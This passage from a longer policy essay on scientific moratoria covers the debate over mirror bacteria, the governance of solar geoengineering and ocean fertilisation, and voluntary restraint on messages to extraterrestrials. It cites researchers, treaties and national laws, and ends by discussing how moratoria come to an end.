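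They may also need to reclassify the case, which they treated as a pure risk-management moratorium. Some opponents now think that no plausible benefit could justify creating a virus able to cause a pandemic, while some virologists regard almost any general restriction as a danger to public health. A better estimate of the accident rate might sway people whose views fall between these positions, but it would not satisfy those at either end. The 2025 order added foreign policy to the dispute by singling out countries such as China and Iran, and laboratory safety tests cannot settle whether Americans should fund research there.

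## Can mirror bacteria be ruled out before anyone is able to make them?

Many molecules have a property called chirality, which means they come in two forms that are mirror images of each other, like left and right hands. The two forms contain the same atoms joined in the same order, but neither can be turned to fit exactly over the other. Living things overwhelmingly use one form of each molecule. They build proteins from left-handed amino acids and DNA from right-handed nucleotides, and nobody knows why.

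Handedness matters because biological molecules bind to each other by shape. An enzyme that breaks down an ordinary sugar may not fit its mirror image, much as a right hand doesn't fit a left glove. According to The Straits Times' *Mirror life and why we should avoid creating it*, people can taste left-handed glucose but cannot metabolise it. Somebody once patented it as a calorie-free sweetener, but it cost too much to make.

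The molecules in a mirror bacterium would be mirror images of those in an ordinary bacterium. It should work just as well, because its parts would still fit one another. No mirror bacteria exist, and evolution could not produce one because it proceeds in small steps and could not reverse so many molecules at once. Someone would have to build the first one in a laboratory, which is far beyond what biologists can do today.

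### The feared harm

*Confronting risks of mirror life* (Adamala, Agashe and colleagues, 2024) warns that the immune systems of humans, animals and plants might fail to recognise mirror bacteria. Ordinary bacteria regularly enter the body through small breaks in the skin and gut, and the immune system normally clears them. But it relies heavily on the shape of their molecules to recognise them. In experiments, mirror proteins resisted being cut into the fragments that alert the immune system, and they did not reliably trigger antibodies. A mirror bacterium might therefore multiply unchecked until it killed its host.

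Most pathogens can infect only some species, because they need special adaptations to get past each host's defences. A mirror bacterium might not need any, so it could threaten a very wide range of species. Outside a host, the viruses that kill bacteria could not infect it, and many microscopic predators might be unable to digest it. It would have less to eat, since much of the food in nature has the wrong handedness, but some common bacteria can grow on nutrients that have no handedness. Adamala and colleagues cannot rule out lethal infections in a substantial fraction of plant and animal species, including humans.

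The scientists at Asilomar dealt with uncertain dangers by matching containment to risk. Adamala and colleagues think no containment would be good enough for mirror bacteria. Laboratories have accidents, and a bacterium designed to depend on an artificial nutrient might evolve to live without it. Even if it didn't, someone else could remove the safeguard or build a version without one. Doctors might protect some people with new drugs, but nobody could treat every wild plant and animal.

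### How researchers changed their minds

A group of scientists had already warned in *Science* in 1992 that mirror organisms would be immune to attack from normal life, but for many years mirror life attracted more enthusiasm than fear. *From mRNA stabilisation to mirror life* describes how the geneticist George Church and the writer Ed Regis proposed it as a self-contained system that would not affect other organisms and could serve as a safe place for experiments and the basis of an industry free from infection. That isolation later became the main reason to fear mirror life, because natural enemies might not be able to stop it.

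*Danger in the mirror* (Ireland, 2026) reports that in 2019 the US National Science Foundation awarded $4 million to a group that wanted to "design, construct and safely deploy synthetic mirror cells". The European Commission and China's main science foundation supported related projects. Kate Adamala of the University of Minnesota and John Glass of the J. Craig Venter Institute recall in *Mirror Bacteria Research Poses Significant Risks, Dozens of Scientists Warn* that they had begun working on a mirror cell around 2018.

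They later joined immunologists, ecologists, plant scientists and biosecurity experts to examine the dangers. Most of the group doubted at first that mirror bacteria could pose a major risk. But by December 2024, 38 members, including Church and the Nobel laureate Jack Szostak, had signed the article in *Science*, which accompanied a 299-page technical report. Adamala had given up her own work on mirror cells. "We're not going to do it," she said, as quoted by ZME Science.

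### What the 38 authors asked for

"Confronting risks of mirror life" recommends that nobody create mirror organisms unless compelling evidence emerges that they would not be extraordinarily dangerous. What it proposes for a piece of research depends on how close that research comes to a living mirror cell.

| Activity | Recommendation |
|---|---|
| Research with the goal of creating mirror bacteria | Do not permit or fund it |
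| Producing a mirror genome or a full set of mirror proteins | Take steps to prevent it |
| Buying mirror-image building blocks of DNA and RNA | Consider monitoring purchases |
| Studying immune responses, detection and countermeasures | Consider open, international programmes that make no mirror bacteria or key precursors |
| Making mirror molecules for research and medicine | No new restrictions |
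| Most research on synthetic cells | Continue |

This is a moratorium in the sense used here because evidence could end it, though Adamala and Glass call it a ban. It has no fixed end date, and they did not say who would judge the evidence. They put the burden of proof on anyone who wants to build a mirror organism, as the strong version of the precautionary principle does.

The condition for ending this moratorium is stricter than the one in the Berg letter of 1974, which either evidence about the danger or adequate containment could satisfy. Adamala and colleagues explicitly reject containment as a solution, so only evidence about the danger could end the moratorium.

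### The response up to October 2026

An outside review was important because the authors had judged their own analysis. Germany's Central Committee on Biological Safety independently reviewed the analysis in 2025 and supported its key findings, according to *Prevention Beats Nonproliferation* (Cuéllar, Hinderstein and Relman, 2025). Relman, a Stanford immunologist, was one of the analysis's 38 authors.

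At the Asilomar anniversary conference in February 2025, participants signed an entreaty against creating mirror life "unless future research convincingly demonstrates that it would not pose severe risks". Some of the signatories argue in Think Global Health that self-restraint by scientists is not enough and must lead to lasting policy. In June, researchers met at the Institut Pasteur in Paris. The institute reports that Margaret Buckingham, who chairs its ethics committee, concluded that nobody should pursue research to create mirror life. At a meeting in Manchester that September, participants discussed which earlier steps toward mirror life to restrict.

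In October 2025, Cuéllar and colleagues made three proposals, drawing on a meeting at the Carnegie Endowment, an American research institute. Scientists should explain the risks clearly and admit what they do not know. As many public and private funders as possible should promise not to support the creation of mirror bacteria, so that researchers cannot simply find another sponsor. Policymakers should work out red lines with others as well as scientists, since some scientists may want to protect their own research.

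Several American funders have made such a promise. In October 2025, Britain's main public research funder, UKRI, merely added mirror biology to its guidance on research with "potential misuse risk". UNESCO's International Bioethics Committee recommended a precautionary global moratorium, but neither the committee nor the scientific meetings can bind anyone.

In March 2026, the UN Secretary-General's Scientific Advisory Board called the risks of self-replicating mirror life "extraordinarily high" and recommended a global forum to develop rules. The board also warned that further progress could make mirror life cheaper and simpler to create, "increasing the range of actors who might attempt" it (BBC Science Focus, *'Mirror life is a very, very bad idea'*).

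The firmest measure so far is the *Policy for Stopping High-Risk Life Sciences Research*, which the United States Government (2026) issued on 20 July 2026. President Trump's 2025 order had called for this replacement policy by September 2025. The policy prohibits federal funding for all dangerous gain-of-function research, which, according to a footnote, includes the "creation of mirror organisms". Agencies have 180 days to issue detailed guidance, and the suspension under the 2025 order continues until they have done so and set up the new review system.

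This prohibition is closer to a ban than what the 38 authors requested. The government must review the policy at least every four years, but no particular finding about mirror life would end the prohibition. The prohibition also has gaps. Institutions that receive federal life-science funding must report dangerous research funded by others, but the government acknowledges that stopping all such research in the United States would require further legislation. Purely computational work remains legal unless it involves a country, institution or person on the government's list of concerns.

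Scientists and policymakers met again in Singapore on 28 and 29 September 2026. Some of the hosts wrote in The Straits Times that there was still no binding global ban.

### Where to draw the line

Hardly anyone at these meetings defended building a mirror bacterium that could live in the wild. Deciding how many of the earlier steps to restrict is harder, because useful research on mirror molecules depends on some of the same techniques.

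Mirror molecules last longer in the body because enzymes cannot easily break them down, and they are less likely to provoke an unwanted immune reaction. The Straits Times gives the example of etelcalcetide, which consists almost entirely of right-handed amino acids and treats overactive parathyroid glands in dialysis patients. More than 20 approved medicines contain at least one such amino acid. These drugs cannot reproduce, so a patient who takes one poses no danger to anyone else.

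The sharpest disagreement concerns the ribosome, the structure that assembles proteins in every cell. A mirror version would be a major step towards a mirror cell, but it could also help manufacturers make mirror proteins without cells. Paul-Enguerrand Fady, a biosecurity expert at the Centre for Long-Term Resilience in Britain, would rather nobody made one. He told Ireland he could accept one for manufacturing as long as no one ever put it into an organism or a synthetic cell.

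That condition would be hard to enforce after the knowledge had spread. Sebastian Oehm, one of the 38 authors, wants the line drawn early enough to leave a margin but late enough to preserve most of the useful work. If it came "just before the final bad outcome", he argues, even a small violation would put the world at risk. Oehm co-founded a company that works on mirror proteins, so he has a commercial reason to want the distinction, though he would also bear some of the loss if the line were drawn too early.

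Others would restrict research only at a much later stage. Fujiwara, Aoki and colleagues (2026), in *Mirror life at the crossroads*, report on two symposia held in Japan in 2025. The synthetic biologist Daisuke Kiga suggested allowing "mirror artificial cells" that could hardly survive outside a laboratory, while controlling the mirror genes that might make them hardier. At the meeting of Japanese cell-synthesis researchers, most had no objection to creating such cells if people could control them, but most also resisted red lines that might include their own work.

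The new American rule leaves this dispute largely unsettled. It names mirror organisms but not their components. Other work needs special review only if experts would expect it to produce a dangerous result "with a non-trivial likelihood". A project on one mirror component could probably avoid that review today, because no laboratory can turn the component into an organism. A series of projects could therefore make a mirror cell feasible even if none of them broke the rule.

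One response is to regulate by size. Suppliers could continue to sell mirror DNA containing a few genes but refuse orders that resemble a whole genome. The Straits Times proposes closer scrutiny at each stage instead of a single red line. Under either approach, someone has to decide when research has moved to a more dangerous stage, and RAND's *Mirror life research trajectories* notes that no established mechanism exists for deciding what to restrict and what to monitor.

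### Is the warning premature?

Most published estimates suggest that mirror life is 10 to 30 years away. The Scientist's *Mirror Microbes Could End All Life on Earth* estimates that creating it would take an investment of about $500 million, and Cuéllar and colleagues think $500 million to $1 billion might shorten the timeline. At the Japanese meeting, a leading researcher on synthetic cells said even 100 years might not be enough.

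Progress since the warning gives some support to the shorter estimates. In 2026, researchers at the University of Minnesota reported a synthetic cell, called SpudCell, that could copy its genome, grow and divide for a few generations. Its molecules have normal handedness and it is not truly alive, but it shows that biologists are getting better at making separate components work together. Dario Amodei, head of the AI company Anthropic, argued in January 2026 that a sufficiently powerful AI model could considerably shorten the time needed to make a mirror bacterium.

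If the sceptics are right that mirror bacteria are a long way off, a moratorium on creating them would sacrifice almost nothing, because nobody could make one yet. The long wait is a better argument against tight restrictions on components, because those restrictions would affect drug research now to prevent something that might be a century away.

### Is the danger exaggerated?

David Perrin, a chemist at the University of British Columbia, thinks the evidence that mirror bacteria would evade the immune system is weak. Short chains of mirror amino acids have provoked strong immune responses in some animal studies. He also argues that several common antibiotics do not depend on handedness and that chemists could fairly easily make mirror versions of others. He thinks drug-resistant germs that evolve naturally or jump from animals to humans are likely to be much more dangerous than mirror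 bacteria.

According to the American Association of Immunologists (AAI, 2025), he also criticized the *Science* article for neglecting how complicated virulence is. Many ordinary pathogens rely on molecules that fit their host's, and the mirror versions might not fit. *Microbial Primer*, an introduction to the subject for microbiologists, answers that a mirror bacterium would not need these molecules if the immune system failed to clear it, because the host would be warm and contain enough food for it to grow.

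The evidence on antibiotics is mixed. *Molecular Dynamics Simulations Demonstrate Reduced Antibiotic Affinity to Mirror Bacterial Targets* reports that existing drugs bind less well to mirror targets in simulations, which suggests few would work. Perrin is probably right that chemists could make mirror antibiotics, since these are far simpler than a cell. However, antibiotics usually work alongside the immune system, so they might fail in a patient whose immune system did not respond, and they would do little to protect forests or fisheries.

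Chikara Furusawa, who studies the evolution of microbes, told the Biophysical Society of Japan that the global threat may be relatively low. Natural bacteria often adapt by taking genes from one another, but a mirror bacterium could not use those genes. He estimated that mirror bacteria unable to make certain essential compounds would very probably die out before they evolved the ability to make them. His estimate applies only to bacteria with those defects. Adamala and colleagues expect a mirror bacterium to be as feeble or as robust as the natural strain it copies.

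A theoretical physicist at the other Japanese meeting guessed that a single escaped mirror organism would have almost no chance of survival. But an accident could release a great many. Suppose a million cells escaped and each independently had a one in a million chance of founding a lasting population. The chance that at least one succeeded would be

1 − (1 − 0.000001)^1,000,000 ≈ 0.63.

The true figure could be much lower, because the cells' fates would not be independent. If the soil lacked something they all needed, they would all die.

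Neither side can put a reliable probability on disaster. According to IFLScience, Michael Kay, a biochemist and one of the 38 authors, said the group did not have enough information for a definitive estimate. Someone at the Japanese meeting compared the warnings to a parody that makes water sound terrifying by calling it dihydrogen monoxide and listing only its hazards. The comparison is a fair caution against judging a technology from a list of dangers, but people already know they need water, while the case for a mirror bacterium depends on whether anyone needs one.

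### What would medicine lose?

Wataru Aoki, a biotechnologist at Osaka University, thinks medicine has a good deal to lose from a hasty prohibition. Mirror life could speed up the development of new drugs, long-lasting antibodies and materials such as mirror silk, which a ban would delay. He adds that people can easily imagine risks in advance but discover many benefits only as a technology develops. *The promise and peril of mirror bacteria* also criticizes most discussion for focusing on the dangers.

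Adamala and colleagues reply that chemists can make mirror molecules by other means, so the main known benefit does not require a living mirror bacterium. Participants in the Japanese meeting also thought that cell-free production might deliver many of the benefits. Aoki's argument is therefore strongest on unknown benefits, which nobody can compare with the unknown risks. He also worries that rules tend to stay in place after the reasons for them have gone. Several participants gave the example of genetically modified organisms, whose regulation they thought had proved hard to remove.

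These objections are stronger against controls on components. If regulators treated every large mirror protein as a step towards a mirror cell, patients could lose medicines that pose no danger to anyone else. A moratorium only on making mirror organisms would mainly prevent a remarkable experiment in basic science.

### Stopping before the capability exists

No one has made a mirror bacterium, and the people who issued the warning know of no one trying to. By contrast, biologists paused recombinant DNA research after they had learned to join genes, and the flu researchers paused after they had modified the virus. Cuéllar and colleagues make a similar contrast with nuclear weapons, which countries began trying to control only after the bombing of Hiroshima and Nagasaki.

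The warning also came from people who had wanted to make mirror bacteria. Adamala and Glass gave up a project they found exciting, so critics cannot easily accuse them of attacking someone else's field. But the group that issued the warning had less to lose than this might suggest. No company depends on mirror bacteria, and the group's proposal would not stop research on mirror molecules or most research on synthetic cells, the fields many of them work in. They have not yet had to hold back while a rival was close to success or an investor had a profitable use in mind.

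Agreement among scientists can also leave too little opposition. Researchers working on genetic modification had to defend their work against a wary public, which made both sides explain themselves. For mirror life, scientists are the ones asking for restrictions, and few citizens are likely to demand that the research proceed. At the Japanese meeting, the social scientist Koichi Mikami objected that scientists should not settle the matter alone. *Principles for Communicating the Risks of Mirror Life* (Parker, Crawford and colleagues, 2026) reports that few people outside specialist circles have heard of it.

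### What nobody has tested

Researchers can investigate much of the danger without making a mirror organism. Fady wants them to test next whether immune systems would detect mirror bacteria. He thinks this should not be difficult with money and a suitable laboratory. The Centre for Long-Term Resilience offers grants for experiments on this question and on antibiotics. Scientists could expose immune cells from different species to mirror molecules and measure the response. A strong response would greatly weaken one of the main reasons for the moratorium.

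Such experiments could not show how a whole mirror bacterium would behave in a living animal, or whether it could outcompete natural bacteria in soil or seawater. The Straits Times points out that only creating mirror bacteria could confirm some of these predictions. If the immune experiments gave reassuring results, scientists would still have to decide how much indirect evidence is enough to allow someone to make the first mirror bacterium.

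## What happens when one party can act alone and nobody can forbid it?

Nobody can make a mirror bacterium yet, so governments have time to agree on rules before anyone can break them. They may have less time with solar geoengineering, which would cool the Earth by reflecting some sunlight back into space. It needs no scientific breakthrough, and a single country could pay for it.

The leading method is to use aircraft to release sulphur dioxide in the stratosphere, about 20 km up, where it would turn into tiny reflective droplets. Volcanoes already do this. In 1991 Mount Pinatubo in the Philippines released about 15 million tonnes of sulphur dioxide and cooled the planet by about half a degree for a year or so. Sulphur particles fall out of the lower atmosphere within days or weeks but stay in the stratosphere for 12 to 18 months (Roberts 2026, *Should we block some sunlight to cool the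 planet?*). A modest amount would therefore have a large effect, but aircraft would have to keep replacing it.

In 2018 Wake Smith and Gernot Wagner estimated that a programme of stratospheric aerosol injection would cost about $2.25 billion a year over its first fifteen years. Herzog and Parson describe such methods as hundreds or thousands of times cheaper than cutting emissions to get the same cooling, and think a dozen or so powers could act alone. AI Impacts' *Incentivized technologies not pursued* puts the forgone benefit to the world at $1 trillion to $10 trillion a year by mid-century. If these figures are even roughly right, a country suffering badly from heat could afford to act alone.

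It is harder to imagine a company or a billionaire doing it. Reynolds and Wagner, in *Highly decentralized solar geoengineering*, explored whether non-state actors could use many small high-altitude balloons. Suppose each balloon carries one kilogram of sulphur dioxide. Lifting a million tonnes a year, which might cool the planet by roughly a tenth of a degree, would take

1,000,000,000 kg ÷ 1 kg per balloon = 1,000,000,000 balloons,

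or about 2.7 million a day. Bigger balloons would reduce the number, but governments would still notice and could stop launches from their own territory. The Salata Institute's *Who could afford to geoengineer the planet?* (2026) likewise reports a researcher's finding that rogue players are unlikely to seize control of the Earth's thermostat. The lone actor to worry about is a state, which can protect its own aircraft.

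### What could go wrong

One fear is regional harm. Lazard (2026), in *Planetary Power*, notes that spraying could start to lower the average global temperature within months, but that the cooling would be uneven and would also change rainfall. In some regions, climate models disagree about whether rain would increase or decrease. A country could therefore cool itself and disrupt a neighbour's monsoon, or be blamed for a drought that would have happened anyway.

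Another risk is termination shock, the sudden warming that would follow if the spraying stopped. The particles mask the warming effect of greenhouse gases but don't remove the gases. Herzog and Parson warn that if a programme ran for decades while emissions continued, stopping it could bring back several degrees of warming within months. Because the particles last a year or more, most of that warming may more realistically take a few years to return, which would still be far too fast for many ecosystems and farmers. The shock would happen only if every country capable of spraying stopped or was unable to take over. A war or an economic collapse might cause that, but a change of government in one country probably wouldn't.

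The third fear is that politicians would cut emissions less if they had a cheap substitute. The climate scientist Jessica Wan told O'Callaghan (2026), in *'It's extremely controversial'*, that this worry helped make geoengineering "pretty taboo for a long time". Experiments on individuals don't clearly support this fear. Christine Merk and colleagues found in 2016 that Germans who had learned about stratospheric particles bought more carbon offsets than those who hadn't. But a government facing an election and a powerful oil industry may behave differently from a volunteer. Breakthrough Journal's *Why I Oppose Solar Geoengineering* also lists armed conflict among the standard objections, and notes that reflecting sunlight doesn't stop carbon dioxide from acidifying the oceans.

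### The restraints and their legal force

In October 2010 the parties to the Convention on Biological Diversity, which include almost every country, adopted decision X/33, which invites governments to ensure that no climate-related geoengineering that may affect biodiversity takes place until there is an adequate scientific basis for it and proper consideration of its risks. Small-scale research in a "controlled setting" is exempt if it meets certain conditions. La Jornada's *Clima y biodiversidad* (2024), a newspaper article critical of geoengineering, reports that the parties reaffirmed this moratorium by consensus in November 2024 and says that none of its conditions has been met.

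The decision is a moratorium in the sense used here, but Herzog and Parson classify it as non-binding, and the United States never ratified the convention. Its scope is also unclear. La Jornada interprets the exemption as covering only contained experiments. A researcher who wants to release a kilogram of chalk from a balloon could argue that the decision doesn't apply because so little chalk cannot affect biodiversity.

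Governments have gone further on ocean fertilisation, which means adding iron or other nutrients to the sea so that plankton grow, absorb carbon dioxide and carry some of it down when they die. In 2008 the parties to two treaties on dumping waste at sea, the London Convention and the newer London Protocol, resolved that nobody should be allowed to do this except for legitimate research. According to Columbia Law School's *International Governance of mCDR* (2025), they treated fertilisation for other purposes as dumping. In 2010 they added a framework for deciding which projects count as research.

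These resolutions didn't bind anyone, and in 2012 a company owned by a village in western Canada spread about 100 tonnes of iron compounds in the Pacific, hoping to revive the salmon fishery and sell carbon credits. The following year, the parties to the London Protocol adopted an amendment that would be legally binding. It would prohibit putting material in the sea for any listed type of marine geoengineering, unless the list allows a permit. Only ocean fertilisation is listed so far, and a country may permit it for legitimate research.

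The amendment is still not in force. Marine Link's *UK First to Accept Marine Geoengineering Amendments* (2016) reports that the first acceptance took almost three years, and IMO's *Marine geoengineering*, published by the UN shipping agency that hosts the treaty, lists only nine by 2025. Amendments to the protocol need two-thirds of the parties, as University of Oregon's *Amendment to Article 6 of the Protocol* explains in connection with an earlier one. The protocol has more than fifty parties, so at least 34 must accept. Nine in twelve years is a rate of 0.75 a year, and

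34 ÷ 0.75 ≈ 45 years,

which would bring the amendment into force around 2058. The parties know this is a problem. In IMO's *Statement on Marine Geoengineering*, issued in 2025, they announced a plan to increase ratifications and expressed concern about private and commercial projects. According to PortNews' *IMO adopts assessment frameworks for three marine geoengineering methods*, they adopted research frameworks in October 2026 for fertilisation, for making seawater more alkaline and for sinking plant matter. A framework for making the ocean surface more reflective, which they had also been drafting, was not among the three. None of these rules covers particles in the stratosphere.

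In January 2022, a group of academics launched a campaign for a Solar Geoengineering Non-Use Agreement. They want governments to promise not to fund the development of solar geoengineering, allow outdoor experiments, grant patents on it, deploy it or support it as a policy option in international bodies. They propose no date or finding that would end these commitments, so this would be a ban. No treaty has resulted, but the idea has spread. *Recenti sviluppi della geoingegneria evidenziano i pericoli della normalizzazione* (Church, 2026), a campaigner's account, points to decisions by African ministers and growing support among Pacific island states. It also reports that in April 2026 the Council of the European Union called for a moratorium on deployment, which would reinforce the one from 2010.

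National and state laws can impose penalties, but only within their own borders. Mexico announced in January 2023 that it would prohibit solar geoengineering experiments. Tennessee passed a ban in 2024, and Florida and Louisiana followed in 2025. In Florida, a violation is a felony with a fine of up to $100,000. Some people supported these state laws because they falsely believed that aircraft were already spraying the public with chemicals. The laws still apply to real experiments, but a researcher can avoid them by working in another state.

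| Restraint | Scope | How it ends | Legal force |
|---|---|---|---|
| Decision X/33 (2010) | Climate geoengineering that may affect biodiversity, except small controlled research | Adequate science and consideration of the risks | None; invites governments to act |
| London Protocol amendment (2013) | Ocean fertilisation, except permitted research | No end date | Binding on parties that accept it, once in force |
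| Non-Use Agreement (2022) | Development, outdoor experiments and deployment of solar geoengineering | No end | None; a proposal |
| Florida's law (2025) | Releasing substances to change the weather, temperature or sunlight | Repeal | Binding within Florida |

Attempts at a broader agreement have failed. Lazard counts two resolutions on reflecting sunlight that were proposed at the UN Environment Assembly but not adopted. Herzog and Parson conclude that, for almost everything but ocean fertilisation, a country may act over its own territory, the territory of consenting states or the high seas. It must still respect general principles of international law, such as those on cross-border harm and environmental assessment, and a 1977 treaty prohibits its parties from using environmental modification as a weapon.

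Some lawyers think the general principles go further. *Precaution means non-use* (University of Amsterdam, 2026) reports the view that international law already weighs against using solar geoengineering. But a warming climate is also dangerous, and as its effects get worse, Herzog and Parson expect people to disagree about which course is the cautious one. Even if the lawyers are right, no court could quickly stop a determined major power.

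### Eighteen proposals under one name

Herzog and Parson collected eighteen moratorium proposals, whose sponsors included the editors of *Nature*, Greenpeace, a former British chief scientific adviser and researchers who want to do field experiments. The sponsors disagree about what a moratorium should do.

Some proposals separate research from deployment by size, such as how much material an experiment releases. Others separate them by purpose, though the same balloon flight could improve both climate models and spraying equipment. Some ask scientists to stop voluntarily, while others want governments to use funding or law. Some sponsors would end the moratorium once there was an agreement on how to govern research, while others would wait for an agreement on all climate engineering. Two people could therefore support "a moratorium" even if one wanted to start an experiment next year and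 the other wanted to prevent it permanently.

In 2013 Parson and the physicist David Keith proposed two thresholds. Countries would suspend anything above the larger one and allow research below the smaller one under ordinary oversight. This addresses the main practical problem, that a harmless test and a global intervention differ only in degree, but it doesn't settle what to do about experiments between the thresholds. Herzog and Parson would set an initial term of about ten years, redraw the limits as people learn more, and give political approval more weight for larger interventions.

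### The trials that stopped and the balloons that flew

SPICE, a British project, planned in 2011 to test its equipment by pumping about 150 litres of water through a hose attached to a balloon 1 km up. The water was harmless and would not have cooled anything. The researchers cancelled the trial in 2012 after critics complained about a lack of public consultation and a conflict of interest, since two people involved had applied for a related patent.

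SCoPEx, a Harvard project, would have released up to 2 kg of calcium carbonate, the main ingredient of chalk, at an altitude of about 20 km and measured how the particles behaved. In 2021 the team planned a flight in northern Sweden to test the balloon without releasing any particles. The Saami Council, which represents the region's indigenous people, objected, and an independent advisory committee recommended waiting until the team had consulted people in Sweden. The flight never took place, and Harvard ended the project in March 2024. A few months later, the city council of Alameda, California, refused to let University of Washington researchers continue spraying sea salt from a decommissioned aircraft carrier, although the city's consultants had found no measurable risk to health.

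In 2022 the founder of Make Sunsets, an American start-up, launched two balloons in Mexico carrying a few grams of sulphur dioxide, without asking permission or tracking where they went. The launches prompted the Mexican announcement. The company then moved its flights to the United States, selling "cooling credits" to pay for them. American federal law requires people who modify the weather to report it, but not to get approval first. In 2025 the Environmental Protection Agency demanded information from the company.

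Stardust, a more ambitious Israeli-American company, raised $60 million in 2025 to develop its own reflective particle and says it would deploy the particle only for governments. Public money has also returned, with Britain's Advanced Research and Invention Agency committing about £57 million in 2025 to research on climate cooling, including some small outdoor experiments. Yet Green found in *A Fringe Climate Solution Moves Into the Mainstream* (2026) that no national government had taken up the cause. She also reports that a UN Environment Programme paper described reflecting sunlight as a last resort and found that the science didn't support it as a viable response to climate change. Church complains that the paper still called for more research.

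### Does a moratorium stop only the careful?

Supporters of research often argue that a moratorium restrains careful scientists and leaves the field to people who ignore it. The trials seem to support this. Harvard had an advisory committee that could recommend a delay, while Make Sunsets answered only to its customers. Herzog and Parson observed the same pattern in 2016. Without legitimate public research programmes, the few experiments that went ahead relied on private money, unclear rules or hidden intentions, and mostly provoked opposition while teaching scientists little.

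Ocean fertilisation is a less clear case. Scientists ran about a dozen open-sea experiments between 1993 and 2009 and then largely stopped, while the Canadian company dumped its iron in 2012. But the resolutions explicitly allowed research, and disappointing results may explain just as well why the scientists stopped. By 2016 there was growing evidence that fertilisation wouldn't do much for the climate.

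The cancelled trials are also weak evidence against a formal moratorium, because none of them violated one. Public opposition and cautious universities and funders stopped them. A clear rule that allowed small experiments might have protected SCoPEx, since its organisers could have shown that the experiment was well below the limit. Protecting small experiments in this way is one of the best arguments for a moratorium on large interventions, and researchers such as Keith have made it.

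Careless actors have so far been too small to affect the climate. Make Sunsets measures its releases in grams and kilograms, whereas noticeable cooling takes around a million tonnes a year. A moratorium on deployment therefore needs to restrain governments and the companies that might work for them, which are easier to find than a person launching balloons. The objection that a moratorium restrains only the conscientious is much stronger against a voluntary halt to small experiments, because only conscientious researchers would respect it.

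Church argues that small experiments couldn't answer the main questions, because only prolonged, large-scale deployment would reveal the effects on the planet. That is partly true, since releasing a few kilograms of chalk wouldn't show how spraying would affect the monsoon. But it could show how particles clump together or react with ozone, and Roberts reports that scientists still disagree by a factor of two about some of the basic physics. If a government panicked during a famine and began spraying, it would be better to have the results of such experiments beforehand.

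### Messages to other stars

Sending a message to extraterrestrials is much cheaper than cooling the planet, and people have done it repeatedly. In 1974 astronomers used the radio telescope at Arecibo, Puerto Rico, to send a picture made of 1,679 binary digits towards a star cluster about 25,000 light years away. Martin Ryle, Britain's Astronomer Royal, protested that this might be dangerous. From 1999 the Russian radio astronomer Alexander Zaitsev led several transmissions from a dish in Crimea to much closer stars. One of them, sent in 2008 with contributions from users of a social network, will reach Gliese 581 in 2029. Also in 2008, a snack company beamed an advertisement into space.

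In February 2015 more than two dozen scientists, writers and entrepreneurs signed a statement opposing further messages to extraterrestrials until there had been a worldwide scientific, political and humanitarian discussion. The signatories included Elon Musk, the writer David Brin and Dan Werthimer, who searches for alien signals at Berkeley. They argued that nobody can know whether aliens would be friendly or hostile, and that a few people with access to powerful transmitters shouldn't decide for everyone.

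This amounts to a voluntary moratorium with a clear scope, but the signatories named no body to hold the discussion and no test for when it would be over. In October 2017 METI International, which Douglas Vakoch had founded to send such messages, transmitted music and a mathematics lesson from Norway to a star 12.4 light years away.

### The senders' reply

Vakoch argues that it is too late to hide, because radio and television have been leaking into space for decades and any civilisation able to travel here and harm us could already detect us. In 2025 the astronomer Sofia Sheikh and colleagues calculated how far away a civilisation with our technology could detect different signals from Earth. It could detect planetary radar like that of the old Arecibo telescope from up to 12,000 light years away, but mobile phone networks from only about four.

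The radar figure supports Vakoch, but only for observers who happened to be in the beam. Astronomers point radar at planets and asteroids, so it sweeps only briefly past any star behind them. A deliberate message, by contrast, is aimed at one star, repeated and designed to be understood. Vakoch's argument also implies that if aliens with much better telescopes already know about us, a message would add little danger, but they would learn little from it except that we want to talk.

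Zaitsev was more concerned about the consequences of silence. If every civilisation listens and none transmits, nobody will ever hear anything. Vakoch adds that contact might bring knowledge that could help humanity survive. Both are right that silence has drawbacks, but it would make more sense for another civilisation to speak first. We have had radio for little more than a century, so most civilisations we could reach by radio would probably be much older and better able to protect themselves. We could listen for a few more centuries and lose little by waiting.

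Neither side has the evidence to estimate a probability. The feared disaster requires someone to exist within range, receive the message, wish us harm and be able to inflict it across light years. Each condition may be very unlikely, and the hoped-for benefit depends on a similar chain of conditions. Further searches for alien signals could make the debate less speculative if they detected one, but finding nothing would not rule out listeners.

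No binding international rule covers radio messages sent to possible alien civilizations. The International Academy of Astronautics has voluntary principles against answering a detected alien signal before international consultation, but they don't apply to messages sent when no signal has been received. Radio regulators allocate frequencies to prevent interference with other users, not to control the content of messages sent into space. The Outer Space Treaty's clause on harmful contamination was written for spacecraft and would be difficult to extend to radio waves.

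### Which of them could still be stopped?

Directed panspermia and transformative AI both raise the fear that one party will decide for the whole planet, so the unilateralist's curse applies to both. They differ in what everyone else can do after that party has acted.

| | Solar geoengineering | A message to another star |
|---|---|---|
| Preparation | Years, to build a fleet of aircraft | Days or weeks, with access to a dish |
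| Would others notice in time? | Very probably | Only if the sender announced it |
| First sign of the result | Months for temperature, much longer for rainfall | At least twice the travel time of light |
| What stopping does | Lets the particles fall out in a year or two | Prevents further messages only |

A country that began spraying particles to cool the climate would have to increase the dose over several years. Other governments could measure the particles, object, impose sanctions or offer a deal, and if the spraying stopped early, the climate would largely return to its previous course. However, natural variation could hide a change in rainfall for a long time. Stopping would also become more dangerous as the programme grew. It would hardly matter if the programme were offsetting a tenth of a degree of warming, but could be a disaster if it were offsetting two degrees. A moratorium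 on deployment would therefore be most useful before anyone comes to depend on the cooling, but a violation in the first few years need not be disastrous.

A radio message travels at the speed of light, so nothing can overtake it. The earliest possible answer to the 2017 transmission would arrive after

2 × 12.4 = 24.8 years,

in about 2042, and an answer from the cluster that Arecibo targeted would take some 50,000 years. Until then, nobody can learn whether the message did any harm, and by then nobody can undo it. Any restraint has to work before the transmission. The people best placed to apply it are the owners of the few dishes powerful enough to reach another star, many of which depend on public money. They could refuse to rent them out for this purpose without waiting for a treaty, at least until somebody else builds a cheaper transmitter.

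## Why do most moratoria end or get rewritten?

Most moratoria eventually end or get rewritten because someone new enters the field, such as the builder of a cheaper radio transmitter, a new government takes office, a new technique appears, or the question that prompted the moratorium is answered. Some of these endings mean that the moratorium worked, and others that its supporters lost patience or control.

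### How moratoria end

Many moratoria end because they were designed to. In 1974, the US Congress suspended federally supported research on living human fetuses only until a new commission made its recommendations, due in four months. A moratorium can also end when research answers the question that prompted it, as when tests showed that the standard laboratory strain of *E. coli* was harmless and the NIH relaxed its rules on recombinant DNA. Permanent rules can also replace a moratorium, as when the European Union rewrote its law on genetically modified crops and resumed approvals.

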